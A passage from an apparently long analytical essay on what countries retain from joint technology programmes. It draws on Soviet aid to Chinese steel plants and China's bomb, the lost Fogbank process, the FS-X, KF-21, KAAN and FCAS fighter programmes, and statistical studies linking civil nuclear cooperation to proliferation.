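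For the first two years the Soviet machines alone made no measurable difference, probably because the workers had trouble operating them. After seven years, plants with only the machines were producing 12 per cent more than plants with neither machines nor training. That advantage then shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer statistically significant. Plants with both machines and training produced 7.9 per cent more than machines-only plants after two years, 19.1 per cent more after 20 years and 48.7 per cent more after 40. Productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour, capital and materials, followed nearly the same pattern.

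No plant received teachers without machines, so the study cannot show what training would have achieved by itself.

### Why the gap kept growing

Some of the training helped immediately. Soviet experts introduced systematic sampling of the molten metal, which cut the time needed to determine its chemical composition from 50 minutes to two, so operators could correct a batch while making it. The experts also taught routine maintenance. Within five years, plants that received the training were scrapping less steel, losing fewer hours to breakdowns and burning less coke per ton of good metal than plants with the same machines but no training.

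The Soviet furnaces were obsolete by the late 1960s, so better habits in using them can't explain a gap that was still widening in the 1990s. Continuous casting, which turns molten steel directly into slabs and bars, had overtaken them. The trained plants were much more likely to install it. They were also more likely to adopt the basic oxygen process, a faster way of making steel from molten iron, which they developed domestically while China was largely closed to foreign technology. Giorcelli and Li link this to a part of the training that encouraged plants to set up their own research laboratories. The trained plants also ran schools for technicians, which were especially valuable during the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76, when most advanced education in China stopped.

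The alliance's main lasting effect was absorptive capacity. The Soviet teachers left behind plants whose staff could keep learning after the original lessons were out of date. This was a stronger form of retention than the British bomb designers achieved by writing a manual from memory. It suggests that a government leaving a joint programme should care more about whether its people can train others than about the files it takes home.

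After China began to open to trade in 1978, the trained plants exported 33.9 per cent more steel to Western countries than the machines-only plants did. They bought less foreign machinery to replace existing equipment and more to supplement it. Suppliers and customers of the trained plants produced about 20 per cent more than those of the machines-only plants, partly because the trained plants opened their courses to engineers from related firms. Into the late 1990s, universities in the counties that had hosted Soviet teachers were more likely to offer degrees in science and engineering.

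The benefits did not reach everyone nearby. Giorcelli and Li discuss a 2022 study by Heblich and colleagues, who compared counties that hosted the 156 Projects with similar counties that did not. The host counties were well ahead in the 1980s but had lost their entire lead by 2010, because they had specialised too narrowly and innovated less. The two findings are compatible, since a trained plant can outperform an untrained one while the region around both declines. A government that wants its country to compete later therefore has to consider the region as well as the plant.

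Even among the plants, training was not necessary for staying in business. All 304 were still operating in 2000, although after 40 years a plant that had received only machines made about a third less steel than a trained one, a serious handicap. It is hard to know how much their survival shows, because the Chinese state hardly ever let a factory close before the 1990s. Some of the weaker plants might have closed in an open market.

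The 156 Projects were also aid rather than joint research, so the study is evidence about what a country keeps once it has learned something, but it doesn't measure how much a country would learn as a research partner. Steel was an old industry, too, although the Soviet blast furnaces of the 1950s were among the best in the world. In a fast-moving field, know-how from a cancelled programme could lose its value before anyone had time to build on it.

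There is some evidence that the result is not unique to China. *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* examines an earlier transfer of technology to the Soviet Union. During the first Five-Year Plan, more than 5,000 North American specialists went to work in Soviet Karelia, on the Finnish border. Wood-industry enterprises there made large and lasting productivity gains, which depended on local workers' existing skills and the absence of a language barrier. The Soviet experts in China had to work through interpreters, which makes their results more impressive.

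### Soviet help with the Chinese bomb

Nuclear weapons were much closer to the technological frontier, and Soviet leaders were far more careful about what they shared. In October 1954 Mao told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he hoped for help with a nuclear programme. Khrushchev tried to talk him out of it, then offered a small research reactor. Drawing on Chinese and Russian archives, Shen and Xia (2012) argue in *Between Aid and Restriction* that Khrushchev made the offer because he needed Mao's support in the struggle to succeed Stalin. In January 1955 the Chinese leadership secretly approved a weapons programme, and it accepted Soviet civil assistance with that programme in mind.

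In 1957 Mao backed Khrushchev again, this time after rivals had nearly removed him, and Khrushchev agreed to help with the bomb itself. In an agreement of 15 October, the Soviet Union promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and sample missiles. It was one of six nuclear agreements between the two countries, which together covered nearly every step from finding uranium to testing a weapon.

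Most of this was aid too, but the nuclear research institute at Dubna, near Moscow, was fully joint research. Eleven socialist countries founded it in March 1956. The Soviet Union paid half the costs and China 20 per cent, and the rules entitled all members to the results. The physicist Wang Ganchang worked there for more than three years and became a vice-director. He recalled that the Soviet scientists shared whatever their Chinese colleagues did not know. Shen and Xia think that Dubna supplied much of the theoretical grounding and many of the people for the Chinese bomb. Some of the praise they quote appeared in 1957 in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, which was unlikely to print complaints about an ally. Still, for a fifth of the costs, China got its physicists access to the largest accelerator of its type in the world.

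Soviet specialists in China had less freedom. In the summer of 1958, a group from the Soviet weapons laboratory lectured on how a bomb works and how to assemble one. Each was supposed to cover only the part of a 1951 design he had been responsible for, and Moscow rejected a proposal to share a more advanced one. The general who went to train missile crews in 1959 had orders to discuss only equipment that China already had. Other advisers had no clear instructions and, fearing punishment, repeated what their hosts could have read in a newspaper. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the Chinese weapons effort, concluded that the Soviet Union wanted China to copy outdated equipment and stay well behind.

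Khrushchev soon regretted his promises. In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival government on Taiwan, without consulting him. It then failed to hand over an American missile it had captured. In June 1959 the Soviet Union went back on its promise to send the model bomb, and the last of its nuclear advisers left in August 1960. By then the programme had reached very different stages in different areas:

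| Part of the programme | State when Soviet help ended |
|---|---|
| Research reactor and cyclotron | Working since 1958 |
| Uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou | Nearly complete |
| Reactor for making plutonium | Foundations only |
| Bomb design | Lectures on the 1951 design, but no model |
| Missiles | Samples of the R-2, already obsolete in the Soviet Union, and trained crews |

The official Chinese history attributes the bomb to China's own efforts after inadequate Soviet help. Ichikawa (2019), in *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"*, challenges that account. He cites letters from 1954 onwards in which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, urged his government to send China more nuclear technology. He also cites Soviet specialists' recollections of shipping uranium enrichment machines to China, including a separator with 250 tons of electromagnets. He suggests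 that the state of the plants in 1960 helps explain why China prioritized a uranium bomb over a plutonium one.

Liu and Liu, two scholars at China's National University of Defense Technology, gave a more technical assessment in a 2009 article that Shen and Xia rate among the best on the subject. They found that the Soviet Union shared advanced technology for the research reactor but not for the enrichment plant, and in particular not for the diffusion barrier, the porous membrane that separates the two kinds of uranium. This need not contradict Ichikawa, because the Soviet Union could have delivered the machines without explaining how to make their most difficult part. Roughly the same thing happened at the steel plants that received furnaces but no one to teach the workers.

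### After the experts left

Shen and Xia report that the withdrawal delayed many projects, because equipment had not arrived, designs were unfinished or the Chinese lacked the expertise to continue. According to the Nuclear Museum, Soviet engineers still knew exactly where every nuclear site was after the withdrawal, so China, fearing an attack, built a new and partly underground design centre at Zitong. The Chinese had probably not foreseen this problem when they accepted Soviet help.

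China's weapons work continued after the last Soviet nuclear advisers left. Three months later, in November 1960, China launched its first short-range ballistic missile. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the Chinese weapons institute had started research on the bomb only early that year, after the ministry in charge had decided to rely on its own resources. Atomic Archive's *Chinese Becomes A Nuclear Nation* lists the first test as a 25-kiloton explosion on a tower on 16 October 1964. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, called the test a farewell firework for Khrushchev. It came less than five years after bomb research began, about as long as Britain and France took.

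The retention premise passes this test fairly easily. The Soviet Union could recall its experts and withhold its model, but it could not take back the reactor, the nearly finished enrichment plant or the training of the people who ran them. Khrushchev admitted as much to a Japanese visitor shortly before the explosion, saying that Chinese scientists had seen how their Soviet colleagues worked.

Soviet leaders and scientists claimed that their help had shortened the Chinese nuclear programme by at least 15 years, a claim that *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects. China tested its bomb less than ten years after deciding to build one, so the Soviet figure implies that it would have needed about 25 years without help, several times as long as any earlier nuclear power took. That seems too long even for a poor country under a Western embargo, although a saving of several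 years is easy to believe. Unlike the steel plants, the bomb programme can't be compared with a similar one that had no Soviet help, so the saving is hard to measure.

China also had skilled people before the Soviet experts came. In a 1954 letter, Kurchatov called Chinese nuclear physics weak overall but named several excellent physicists, including former students of Wolfgang Pauli and Max Born, two founders of quantum theory. Ichikawa thinks Soviet scientists were eager to meet them because some had recently learned the latest Western physics. The missile programme had Qian Xuesen, who had earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology and worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to the Wilson Center. Such people help to explain both why Soviet help was so productive and why China could later do without it. This makes it hard to tell how much the cooperation itself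 contributed, a difficulty the causation premise always faces.

China is therefore a weaker counterexample to the necessity premise than France. No veteran of another country's programme worked on its weapon after 1960, but its designers had heard lectures from men who had built one, and it had an enrichment plant it might not have been able to build alone. China's case shows only that a country can finish a weapon without the partner that helped it start.

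### Losing knowledge without a quarrel

The trained steel plants kept their know-how because they used it every day and taught it to newcomers. A country can lose such knowledge by stopping work, even without a break with a partner. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a material essential to the W76 submarine warhead, and lost the knowledge of how to make it.

American workers made Fogbank, a material used in the W76 warhead, in the 1980s, and production ended in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads, began planning to refurbish the W76 and found that it no longer knew how to make Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, this was because the people in charge had kept few records of the process, almost everyone with experience of it had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant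 remained after the other facilities were demolished.

The agency knew the danger and planned to spend two years practising in a new factory before full production. The factory opened about a year late, and for a time the agency diverted money meant for pilot plant experiments to other warheads. It eventually spent $69 million addressing Fogbank's production problems, and the first refurbished W76 came a year behind schedule, in September 2008.

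GAO thought better management might have prevented the delay, and in a reply published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency later said its new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The loss was therefore smaller than some people suggested. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* points out that they used the episode to argue that the country needed new warheads because it could not maintain the old ones. The knowledge had disappeared in well under the two generations that MacKenzie and Spinardi had imagined for weapons design, but a rich country with a pilot plant and experienced laboratories could recover it within a few years. A state that had learned a process abroad and then let its only team disperse would have much less to start from.

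## How partners limit what others learn: joint fighter aircraft programmes

Soviet advisers in China had orders about what they could discuss, and the Americans kept British scientists at Los Alamos away from plutonium. Companies that build fighter aircraft together restrict one another just as closely, usually by contract, because today's partner may be bidding against them for an export order in ten years. Two countries can therefore pay similar sums into the same programme and leave it with very different abilities, depending largely on which tasks their engineers did and what their partners let them see.

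### Learning races and relative gains

Business researchers have studied the same problem among firms. Hamel (1991), in *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances*, examined nine alliances in detail and found that some partners learned much better than others. Bargaining power shifted towards the firm that learned its partner's skills faster. Hamel traced the differences in learning to whether a firm intended to learn, how open its partner was, and how well its staff could take in what they saw (its absorptive capacity). He also doubted that long alliances are necessarily successful. Nine cases are too few to establish how common these patterns are.

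Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The dynamics of learning alliances*, turned the idea into a model. Partners earn *common benefits* by using what they have learned together in the alliance's own business. A firm earns *private benefits* by taking what it has learned and using it elsewhere, on its own. It can do that as soon as it has learned enough, whereas the common benefits arrive only when both partners have finished learning. The firm that finishes early therefore has to decide whether to wait:

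*stay if common benefits > yearly cost of staying × years until the partner catches up*

Suppose hypothetically that staying in a programme costs a firm €10 million a year, and its partner needs three more years to finish learning. Common benefits of €50 million would justify the €30 million cost of staying, but if they were only €20 million, the firm would leave. The slower partner would then lose its share of the common benefits and the chance to learn from the firm. Each side therefore has reason to learn quickly, and perhaps to keep the other from doing so.

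Partners race hardest to learn from each other when private benefits are large compared with common ones. Khanna and his colleagues connect this to *relative scope*, the share of a firm's markets that the alliance covers. A firm with ten markets and an alliance covering two of them has a relative scope of 0.2, and eight other markets in which to use its partner's know-how. Inkpen (2000), in *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances*, objected that such simple economic models have little to do with how managers run alliances. The objection partly applies to fighter aircraft, because governments start the programmes and firms cannot always leave. But the model explains why openness is risky. *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* points out that a generous partner risks being exploited, while partners who all race to learn reduce what they could have learned together.

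Governments have a further reason to hold back. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that a state may refuse cooperation that would benefit it if the partner would benefit more, because the partner might one day use the advantage against it. He expressed the value of a deal to a state as

*U = V − k(W − V)*

where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is the partner's gain, and *k* measures how much the state minds the gap. If a project is worth 10 to one state and 16 to its partner, and *k* is 0.5, the state values the deal at 7 and accepts it. If *k* is 2, the value falls to −2 and the state refuses, although it would have gained 10 by saying yes. Grieco expected *k* to be higher when the partner was more likely to become an adversary. Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that the worry fades when many states are involved, since a state that refuses one partner may fall behind all the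 others.

Withholding knowledge is a compromise between accepting such a deal and refusing it. The state keeps most of its own gain but reduces its partner's.

### Four ways to hold knowledge back

The most visible way partners limit what others learn is through *work share*, the division of tasks among their companies. Governments negotiate it in percentages, as ITER's members do for the reactor's components, but these percentages measure money or hours, not what engineers learn. Forty per cent of a fighter could mean the fuselage panels and landing gear, or the wing and flight controls, and engineers who make panels from another company's drawings learn only how to make panels.

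A partner can also supply a *sealed component*, or black box, which a report on sdquebec.ca defines as technology that customers buy as it is and cannot understand, copy or modify. The same report quotes Ingo Gerhartz, then head of the German air force, insisting that in a European system "there can be no black boxes". Different national customs on intellectual property make this disagreement harder to settle. According to Meta-Defense's *Intellectual property issues threaten the FCAS program* (2021), French manufacturers traditionally keep the rights to equipment they develop, whereas in Germany the state owns the rights and lets manufacturers use them. A French company can therefore see a request for access that is routine in Germany as a demand for its property.

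Much of a modern fighter's value is in its software. Programmers write source code, which people can read and change, and then convert it into a form that the aircraft's computers can run. A partner with only the converted version can fly the aircraft but cannot easily change how it behaves or add a weapon. The United States refused to give any partner the source code of the F-35, the stealth fighter it developed with other countries. It refused even Britain, the only partner of the highest rank, which had put about $2 billion into development.

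A firm can learn the most by controlling *system integration*, the work of making the airframe, engine, radar and weapons function together. It sees every partner's contribution and finds out why parts do not fit. Flight control work is especially informative. Designers make many fighters unstable so that they turn quickly, which means a computer has to correct the aircraft's attitude many times a second. Whoever writes that program needs detailed data on how the whole aircraft behaves. *Dassault, Exports and the Next Generation Fighter Aircraft* (Tran 2022) reports that in March 2022 Éric Trappier, the head of the French manufacturer Dassault Aviation, named two "red lines" for a European fighter: Dassault had to be its lead architect and lead the work on flight controls.

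### Japan and the FS-X

In the 1980s Japan wanted to design its own fighter, but the United States pressed it to adapt the American F-16 instead. In the spring of 1989 Congress agreed to let General Dynamics transfer F-16 technology to Mitsubishi Heavy Industries for the new aircraft, the FS-X. Japan had built American designs under licence before, including the F-15. According to *Arming Our Allies* (1990), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the FS-X was new because the two countries would develop a major weapon jointly, with Japan paying and a Japanese company in charge.

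The Defense Department defended the deal, while officials at the Commerce Department and others warned that Japan would use the technology to break into the market for civil aircraft. Japan's gains in that market would be private benefits in Khanna's sense, since Japan would earn them outside the joint project. Critics also asked what the United States would get in return. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that American help to allies had eroded the American lead, but thought this might be unavoidable if the United States wanted strong alliances, and perhaps necessary for access to foreign technology later.

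The American and Japanese governments agreed that American firms would do about 40 per cent of the development work and that the United States would have access to Japanese improvements. The United States withheld the source code for the F-16's flight control computer, so Japanese engineers wrote the program themselves. Mitsubishi had already practised computerised flight control on a modified trainer in the 1980s. Japanese engineers also designed a radar and a composite wing, with the lower skin and internal supports cured as a single piece. American workers in Texas built many of the left wings, so some know-how passed from Japan to the United States.

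The aircraft, renamed the F-2, first flew in 1995 and entered service in 2000. Japan bought only 94 production aircraft, fewer than it had planned, at a far higher price than an F-16. Its engineers had gained experience in turning an existing design into a substantially new fighter. Being refused the source code may even have helped them, because they had to do work they could otherwise have copied. But they were able to do that work because of research that came before the joint programme.

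Japan's later record in civil aviation gives little support to the critics. Mitsubishi launched a regional airliner in 2008, flew it in 2015 and cancelled it in February 2023 without delivering one. It had struggled for years to meet the certification rules for passenger aircraft, which a military programme had given it little occasion to learn. Japanese firms make a large part of the Boeing 787, including its composite wings, but as Boeing's suppliers. No one had restricted what Mitsubishi could learn about certification, so the airliner's failure does little to support any claim by American opponents of the FS-X that the restrictions worked.

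Japan has done better in military aviation. The engine maker IHI completed its own prototype fighter engine in 2018, and Japan is now developing a fighter with Britain and Italy through the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). The three countries' companies hold equal shares in the programme. The FS-X probably contributed to Japan's standing in GCAP, along with decades of licensed production and national research. But Japan took more than thirty years to reach that position, and it has still chosen to share the cost and risk of its next fighter.

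### South Korea and the KF-21

South Korea chose the F-35 in 2014 and expected its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, to help with a Korean fighter in return, later named the KF-21. In 2015 the American government refused to release the know-how for integrating four important systems, although it was willing to release 21 other technologies. The refusal caused a political row in Seoul, where critics doubted that the aircraft was still feasible.

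South Korean companies and the state's Agency for Defense Development replaced all four:

| System | What it does | How South Korea replaced the American help |
|---|---|---|
| Electronically scanned radar | Tracks many targets by steering its beam without moving the antenna | Developed at home by the agency and Hanwha Systems, with Israeli help in testing |
| Infrared search and track | Finds aircraft by their heat | Hanwha Systems, working with Italy's Leonardo |
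| Electro-optical targeting pod | Identifies and marks targets on the ground | Hanwha Systems |
| Radio-frequency jammer | Disrupts enemy radar | LIG Nex1, a South Korean electronics company |

The KF-21 first flew in July 2022, seven years after the United States refused to share some of the technology for it, and South Korea ordered its first 20 production aircraft in June 2024. A refusal has much less effect when other countries will sell similar knowledge. If the United States had been the only possible source, the delay might have been much longer.

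South Korea already had experience of developing aircraft by then. Korea Aerospace Industries had developed the T-50, a supersonic trainer, with Lockheed Martin and had flown it in 2002. A defender of the claim that joint research is necessary could plausibly argue that South Korea could do without American help in 2015 only because it had received so much earlier. This argument supports the transfer premise, but it also makes the prerequisite much less demanding, because South Korea would have needed only earlier experience of building aircraft with a partner, not membership of a particular programme. South Korea's KF-21 fighter still depends on an American engine, so the United States can veto its export. The first version also carries its weapons externally, which makes it easier to detect than an F-35.

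Indonesia, the junior partner in the KF-21, agreed to pay about a fifth of the development cost and expected technology in return, but fell behind on its payments. In 2024 South Korea agreed to cut Indonesia's contribution to roughly 600 billion won, little more than a third of the original sum, and to transfer less technology. Although Indonesia joined early in the project, it is unlikely to build a comparable fighter by itself soon.

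### Turkey, the F-35 and KAAN

Turkey joined the F-35 programme in 2002, and its companies came to make more than 900 of the aircraft's parts, including sections of the fuselage, landing gear components and cockpit displays. In July 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the programme for buying Russia's S-400 air defence system. Turkey flew its own stealth fighter, KAAN, on 21 February 2024.

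Turkey was already developing its KAAN fighter when the United States expelled the country from the F-35 programme, so KAAN is not a clear case of a partner leaving a joint programme with enough knowledge to compete. Khollam (2026), in *Turkey's answer to the US F-35 hits key milestone*, writes that KAAN emerged after the removal, but Turkey began planning a national fighter around 2010, hired Britain's BAE Systems in 2017 to help with the design, and exhibited a full-size model in Paris a month before the expulsion. The expulsion gave Turkey a reason to speed up the project.

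The F-35 work taught Turkish companies to make complicated titanium and composite parts to very fine tolerances and under a demanding customer's inspection. These skills are useful in building KAAN. But Lockheed Martin and its main American partners had designed the aircraft, including its shape, and written its software. Turkish engineers had to learn elsewhere how to design a whole stealth fighter, and BAE was one obvious source. Turkish Aerospace Industries had also assembled F-16s since the 1980s and later designed drones and trainers. These other sources of experience make it hard to call the F-35 contracts a prerequisite, though it is impossible to say how much longer KAAN would have taken without them.

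The engine is the biggest import in Turkey's KAAN fighter. KAAN prototypes fly with two American F110s, from the same family as the engines in Turkey's F-16s, and Turkey had received ten of them by July 2026, Khollam reports. A Turkish company has made parts for F110s and assembled them since the 1980s, but that experience did not give Turkey a fighter engine of its own. The planned replacement, the TF35000, is due only after the first 20 to 40 production aircraft. Buying engines can substitute for knowing how to make them, but the seller can stop the sale. In September 2025 Turkey's foreign minister complained that export licences for the engines were stuck in the US Congress. A year later the delivery schedule was becoming clearer, according to *KAAN ve HÜRJET’in Motor Teslimatlarında Takvim Netleşti* (Şencan, 2026).

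The flights so far do not tell us much about whether Turkey can compete. The aircraft that flew in 2024 was a demonstrator for testing basic handling, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Two KAAN prototypes set to fly by year-end* (2026). It made two flights of 13 and 14 minutes and reached 230 knots, a small fraction of the finished fighter's intended speed. The next prototype, P1, is closer to the production design. In August its builders expected to fly it within two months, but Hürriyet Daily News' *KAAN prototype’s first flight targeted by year-end* (2026) gave a later target of the end of October, with the first deliveries to the air force due from late 2028. On 24 November, Yeni Akit's *Dünyanın gözü Kahramankazan'a çevrildi* (2026) still reported that the aircraft could take off at any moment.

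### The quarrel over FCAS

France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined later. The plan combined a new fighter with drones and a "combat cloud", a network through which they would share data. Dassault represented France on the fighter, and Airbus represented Germany and Spain.

*The FCAS "Bras de Fer"* (Tran, 2021) describes how Dassault wanted to protect its rights over fighter technology while Airbus wanted full access to it. Airbus believed that it could not benefit properly from joint development without that exchange. The University of Montpellier's *Delays Surrounding the Aircraft of the Future* quotes Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, asking in response who would protect his company from competition if he shared its know-how and the governments cancelled the programme two years later. Because Dassault already sold the Rafale, a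 fighter it had designed alone, it had more to lose from teaching a competitor than a company with no fighter of its own would have.

Work on the fighter stalled from the summer of 2021 until Dassault Aviation announced an agreement with Airbus in December 2022. The three governments then awarded a €3.2 billion contract for the next phase, which covered research and the design of flying demonstrators (Dassault Aviation, *Europe’s Future Combat Air System*, 2022). But the companies still disagreed about who would manage the project. In March 2026 Trappier said it would die unless Airbus accepted Dassault's leadership (Tran, *Coalition of the Unwilling*, 2026). On 8 June President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz abandoned the joint fighter. Sprenger blames years of argument over leadership and intellectual property (*German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough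 fighter tech*, 2026).

Trappier had been right that the programme might not last, but his company's caution made failure more likely, because a partner who expects a project to fail shares less. Airbus, by contrast, risked paying for a fighter whose most important workings it would never understand.

Both sides say they gained valuable knowledge, and both have reasons to say so. The French defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, told parliament that almost all of the 2.5 billion invested would still be useful, according to Space War's *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040*. The head of the French air force, Jérôme Bellanger, said French teams had made progress on stealth, drones and the combat cloud, and could continue that work at home. He wants the new French fighter flying conventional missions by 2040, according to Ruitenberg (2026), in *France to go it alone on next-gen combat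 aircraft after FCAS collapse*. The defence ministry plans to begin the prototype phase in 2027 and development of the production aircraft in 2029, according to Lausson (2026), in *Successeur du Rafale*. Bellanger also wants France to keep working with Germany on the combat cloud, where the two countries are less likely to be rivals and need their aircraft to communicate.

France can attempt its own fighter because of what it knew before 2017. It left another joint European fighter programme in the 1980s after a similar dispute, according to Air Data News' *Dassault’s stance on FCAS echoes 1980s dispute that led to Rafale*. France then built the Rafale, while its former partners built the Eurofighter. This is a good counterexample to the premise that a country must take part in joint research to compete later, because France left the programme and still built an aircraft that sold well abroad.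 It is weaker evidence that France can afford to do so again. Trappier says Dassault and its French partners could develop the new fighter for well under €50 billion, but they have not yet done so.

Germany's position is less comfortable. Eight German companies, including Airbus Defence and Space and the engine maker MTU, warned in June that a gap in funding would cause an "irreversible" loss of expertise. They were asking for money, so they had a reason to exaggerate, but teams do disperse when work stops, as the makers of Fogbank did. German engineers had gained experience on the Eurofighter, including its flight controls. Even so, the companies emphasised that they wanted to work in a multinational team.

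Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, intends to choose by March 2027 between joining GCAP, which aims to have a fighter in service from 2035, and an Airbus-led project with other European partners, which would take until the early 2040s (Καραϊωσηφίδης 2026, *Γερμανική απόφαση έως τον Μάρτιο για το μαχητικό έκτης γενιάς*). Pistorius wants substantial work for German industry if Germany joins GCAP, but the present members may not accept a newcomer that delays them. Internal German government documents warn that German industry could have a subordinate role (Satam 2026, *German Airbus Workers and Lawmakers Push Back Against Joining GCAP*). The longer Britain, Italy and Japan work on the design, the fewer important decisions remain for German engineers to learn from.

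At the end of November the council representing Airbus workers at Manching, in Bavaria, rejected GCAP outright. It would rather have a German fighter project that foreign partners could join later, which would give German companies much the same control that Dassault had demanded.

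## Civil nuclear cooperation: does taking part cause later weapons programmes?

Fighter programmes are few and each has its own history, so it is hard to tell whether countries learn to compete by taking part or take part because they already can. Civil nuclear cooperation offers many more cases. Since 1950 governments have signed more than 2,000 agreements to share nuclear technology, materials or knowledge for peaceful purposes, and some of the recipients later tried to build nuclear weapons. Political scientists have used these cases to test whether the cooperation itself led to the weapons programmes, a claim close to the causation premise.

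Civil nuclear cooperation is an imperfect match for joint research, because most of it was aid or trade. But it also included fellowships, training in foreign laboratories and shared research institutes. Critics of this cooperation make much the same argument as advocates of joint research, that people who learn a technology from experts can later use it for their own purposes.

### Atoms for Peace and India's test

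President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953. He acknowledged that secrecy was failing and proposed that countries share the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The United States then supplied fuel, laboratory equipment, fellowships for foreign scientists, and research reactors, which are small reactors used for experiments and training rather than electricity. Some of the fuel was uranium enriched enough for a bomb. The Soviet Union and several European countries ran similar programmes. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, uses "Atoms for Peace" in its usual broad sense, to mean all open cooperation of this kind.

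Much of the equipment for a civil nuclear programme can also serve a military one. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. Reprocessing, which chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, can supply material for new fuel or for the core of a weapon.

India is the standard example of civil nuclear cooperation contributing to a weapons programme. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control expert, has said of the Indian bomb, "We basically gave it to them." Canada supplied a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water. According to Fuhrmann's 2008 doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, American training also helped Indian engineers with reprocessing. Between 1958 and 1964 they built their own reprocessing plant, using chemical equipment bought in the United States and Europe. In 1974 India tested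 a device made with plutonium from the Canadian reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion.

The order of events makes India a strong case for the claim that civil nuclear cooperation causes later weapons programmes. The analyst Roberta Wohlstetter wrote in 1978 that Canada and the United States had helped India before it showed much interest in nuclear explosives. If she was right, a desire for the bomb does not explain why India sought the help, and the help may have encouraged that desire.

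India also had advantages that most recipients lacked. Hymans mentions a scientific community large enough to withstand emigration to richer countries, and a civil service, inherited from British rule, that could manage a big programme. Many other countries received research reactors and training but never tested a nuclear device. A single case cannot show how much the help mattered, so researchers turned to statistics.

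### Attempts to measure the effect

Matthew Kroenig studied the most dangerous kind of help, which he called sensitive nuclear assistance: help designing or building a weapon, a significant supply of weapons-grade material, or help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Twelve countries had received it since 1950, and Kroenig found them more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than countries that had not. He found no such effect for ordinary civil help.

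When Fuhrmann added Kroenig's measure to his own model, the estimates implied that a recipient was roughly six to eight times as likely as a similar country to acquire the bomb in a given year. These estimates are very uncertain because there are so few cases, and the 95 per cent range for the higher one runs from 1.2 times to nearly 50. The measure is also very close to the outcome it is meant to explain. A country that has received a bomb design or weapons-grade uranium already has part of a bomb, and suppliers seldom offer bomb designs to governments that do not want the bomb.

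Fuhrmann asked whether ordinary cooperation mattered too. For each year from 1950 to 2000, he counted the agreements each country had signed so far that entitled it to receive nuclear technology, materials or knowledge. He then estimated how this total affected the country's yearly chance of starting a weapons programme or acquiring a weapon, allowing for its wealth, industry, rivalries and political system. Each extra agreement raised the chance of starting a programme by 11 or 12 per cent, and of acquiring a weapon by 12 or 8 per cent, depending on which of two published lists of weapons programmes he used. In a later article, *Spreading Temptation* (2009), he concluded that even training scientists makes nuclear weapons more likely to spread, and that no form of nuclear assistance is free of this risk.

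Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, when its weapons programme began according to one of the lists. Fuhrmann puts the resulting rise in risk at 88 per cent, or 11 per cent for each of the eight added agreements, but the increases compound in a model of this kind, so the rise is about 130 per cent. That is substantial, though much smaller than the effect of having a long-standing rival, which made a country nearly ten times as likely to start a programme.

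Compounding also shows a problem with the measure. Japan had 122 agreements by 2000. At 11 per cent each, they would have made it more than 300,000 times as likely to start a weapons programme as a similar country with none, yet Japan never started one. Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands were also among the ten largest recipients, and none of them appears on either list of weapons programmes. The effect of an agreement therefore can't be the same everywhere. Fuhrmann's count gives a promise to exchange a few trainees the same weight as the delivery of a reactor, and it includes agreements that led to little or nothing. The estimated increase in the risk of starting a programme also falls from 11 per cent per agreement to less than 2 per cent when the model leaves out wealth, industry and the other controls.

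Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow used a narrower measure, technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civil nuclear technology. According to Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), they linked aid related to the fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, to a higher probability of proliferation. Separating this aid from aid for other purposes, such as medical uses of radiation, is better than counting every agreement equally. But governments considering a bomb have more reason to request fuel-cycle aid, which may explain the link better than anything they learn from it.

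Miller studied the largest civil programmes, those with a power reactor in operation or under construction, between 1954 and 2000. In a given year, countries with such a programme had a 0.51 per cent chance of starting to pursue nuclear weapons, against 0.20 per cent for other countries. The higher figure is based on only about four countries. One was Iran, which had stopped work on its reactor by the time its weapons programme began. After adjusting for wealth and industry, Miller found that countries with energy programmes had 40 per cent higher odds of pursuing weapons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Having an industrial base multiplied the odds by seven. In seven of his nine main models, energy programmes were associated with slightly less pursuit of weapons.

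Timing is also evidence against energy programmes being a common cause of weapons programmes. Of the ten countries that had an energy programme while they were pursuing weapons, five started the weapons programme first. Only Argentina had a working power reactor beforehand, and historians dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb.

Miller's study has two main weaknesses. Weapons programmes start so rarely that a moderate effect might not show up in the data. Miller also deliberately left out research reactors and the training that goes with them, which are the parts of civil cooperation most like joint research and the parts that helped India most. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor, so Fuhrmann and Miller were measuring different things and could both be right.

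Philipp Bleek's models, which Hymans summarises, supported neither Kroenig nor Fuhrmann, and in some of them countries that had received civil nuclear assistance were significantly less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek did not believe that assistance could have held anyone back, and suspected that some factor missing from his models had produced the result. Alexander Montgomery got a similar result but took it more seriously. He argued that suppliers often fail to pass on tacit knowledge, and that many recipients lack the absorptive capacity to do more than run the equipment they are given.

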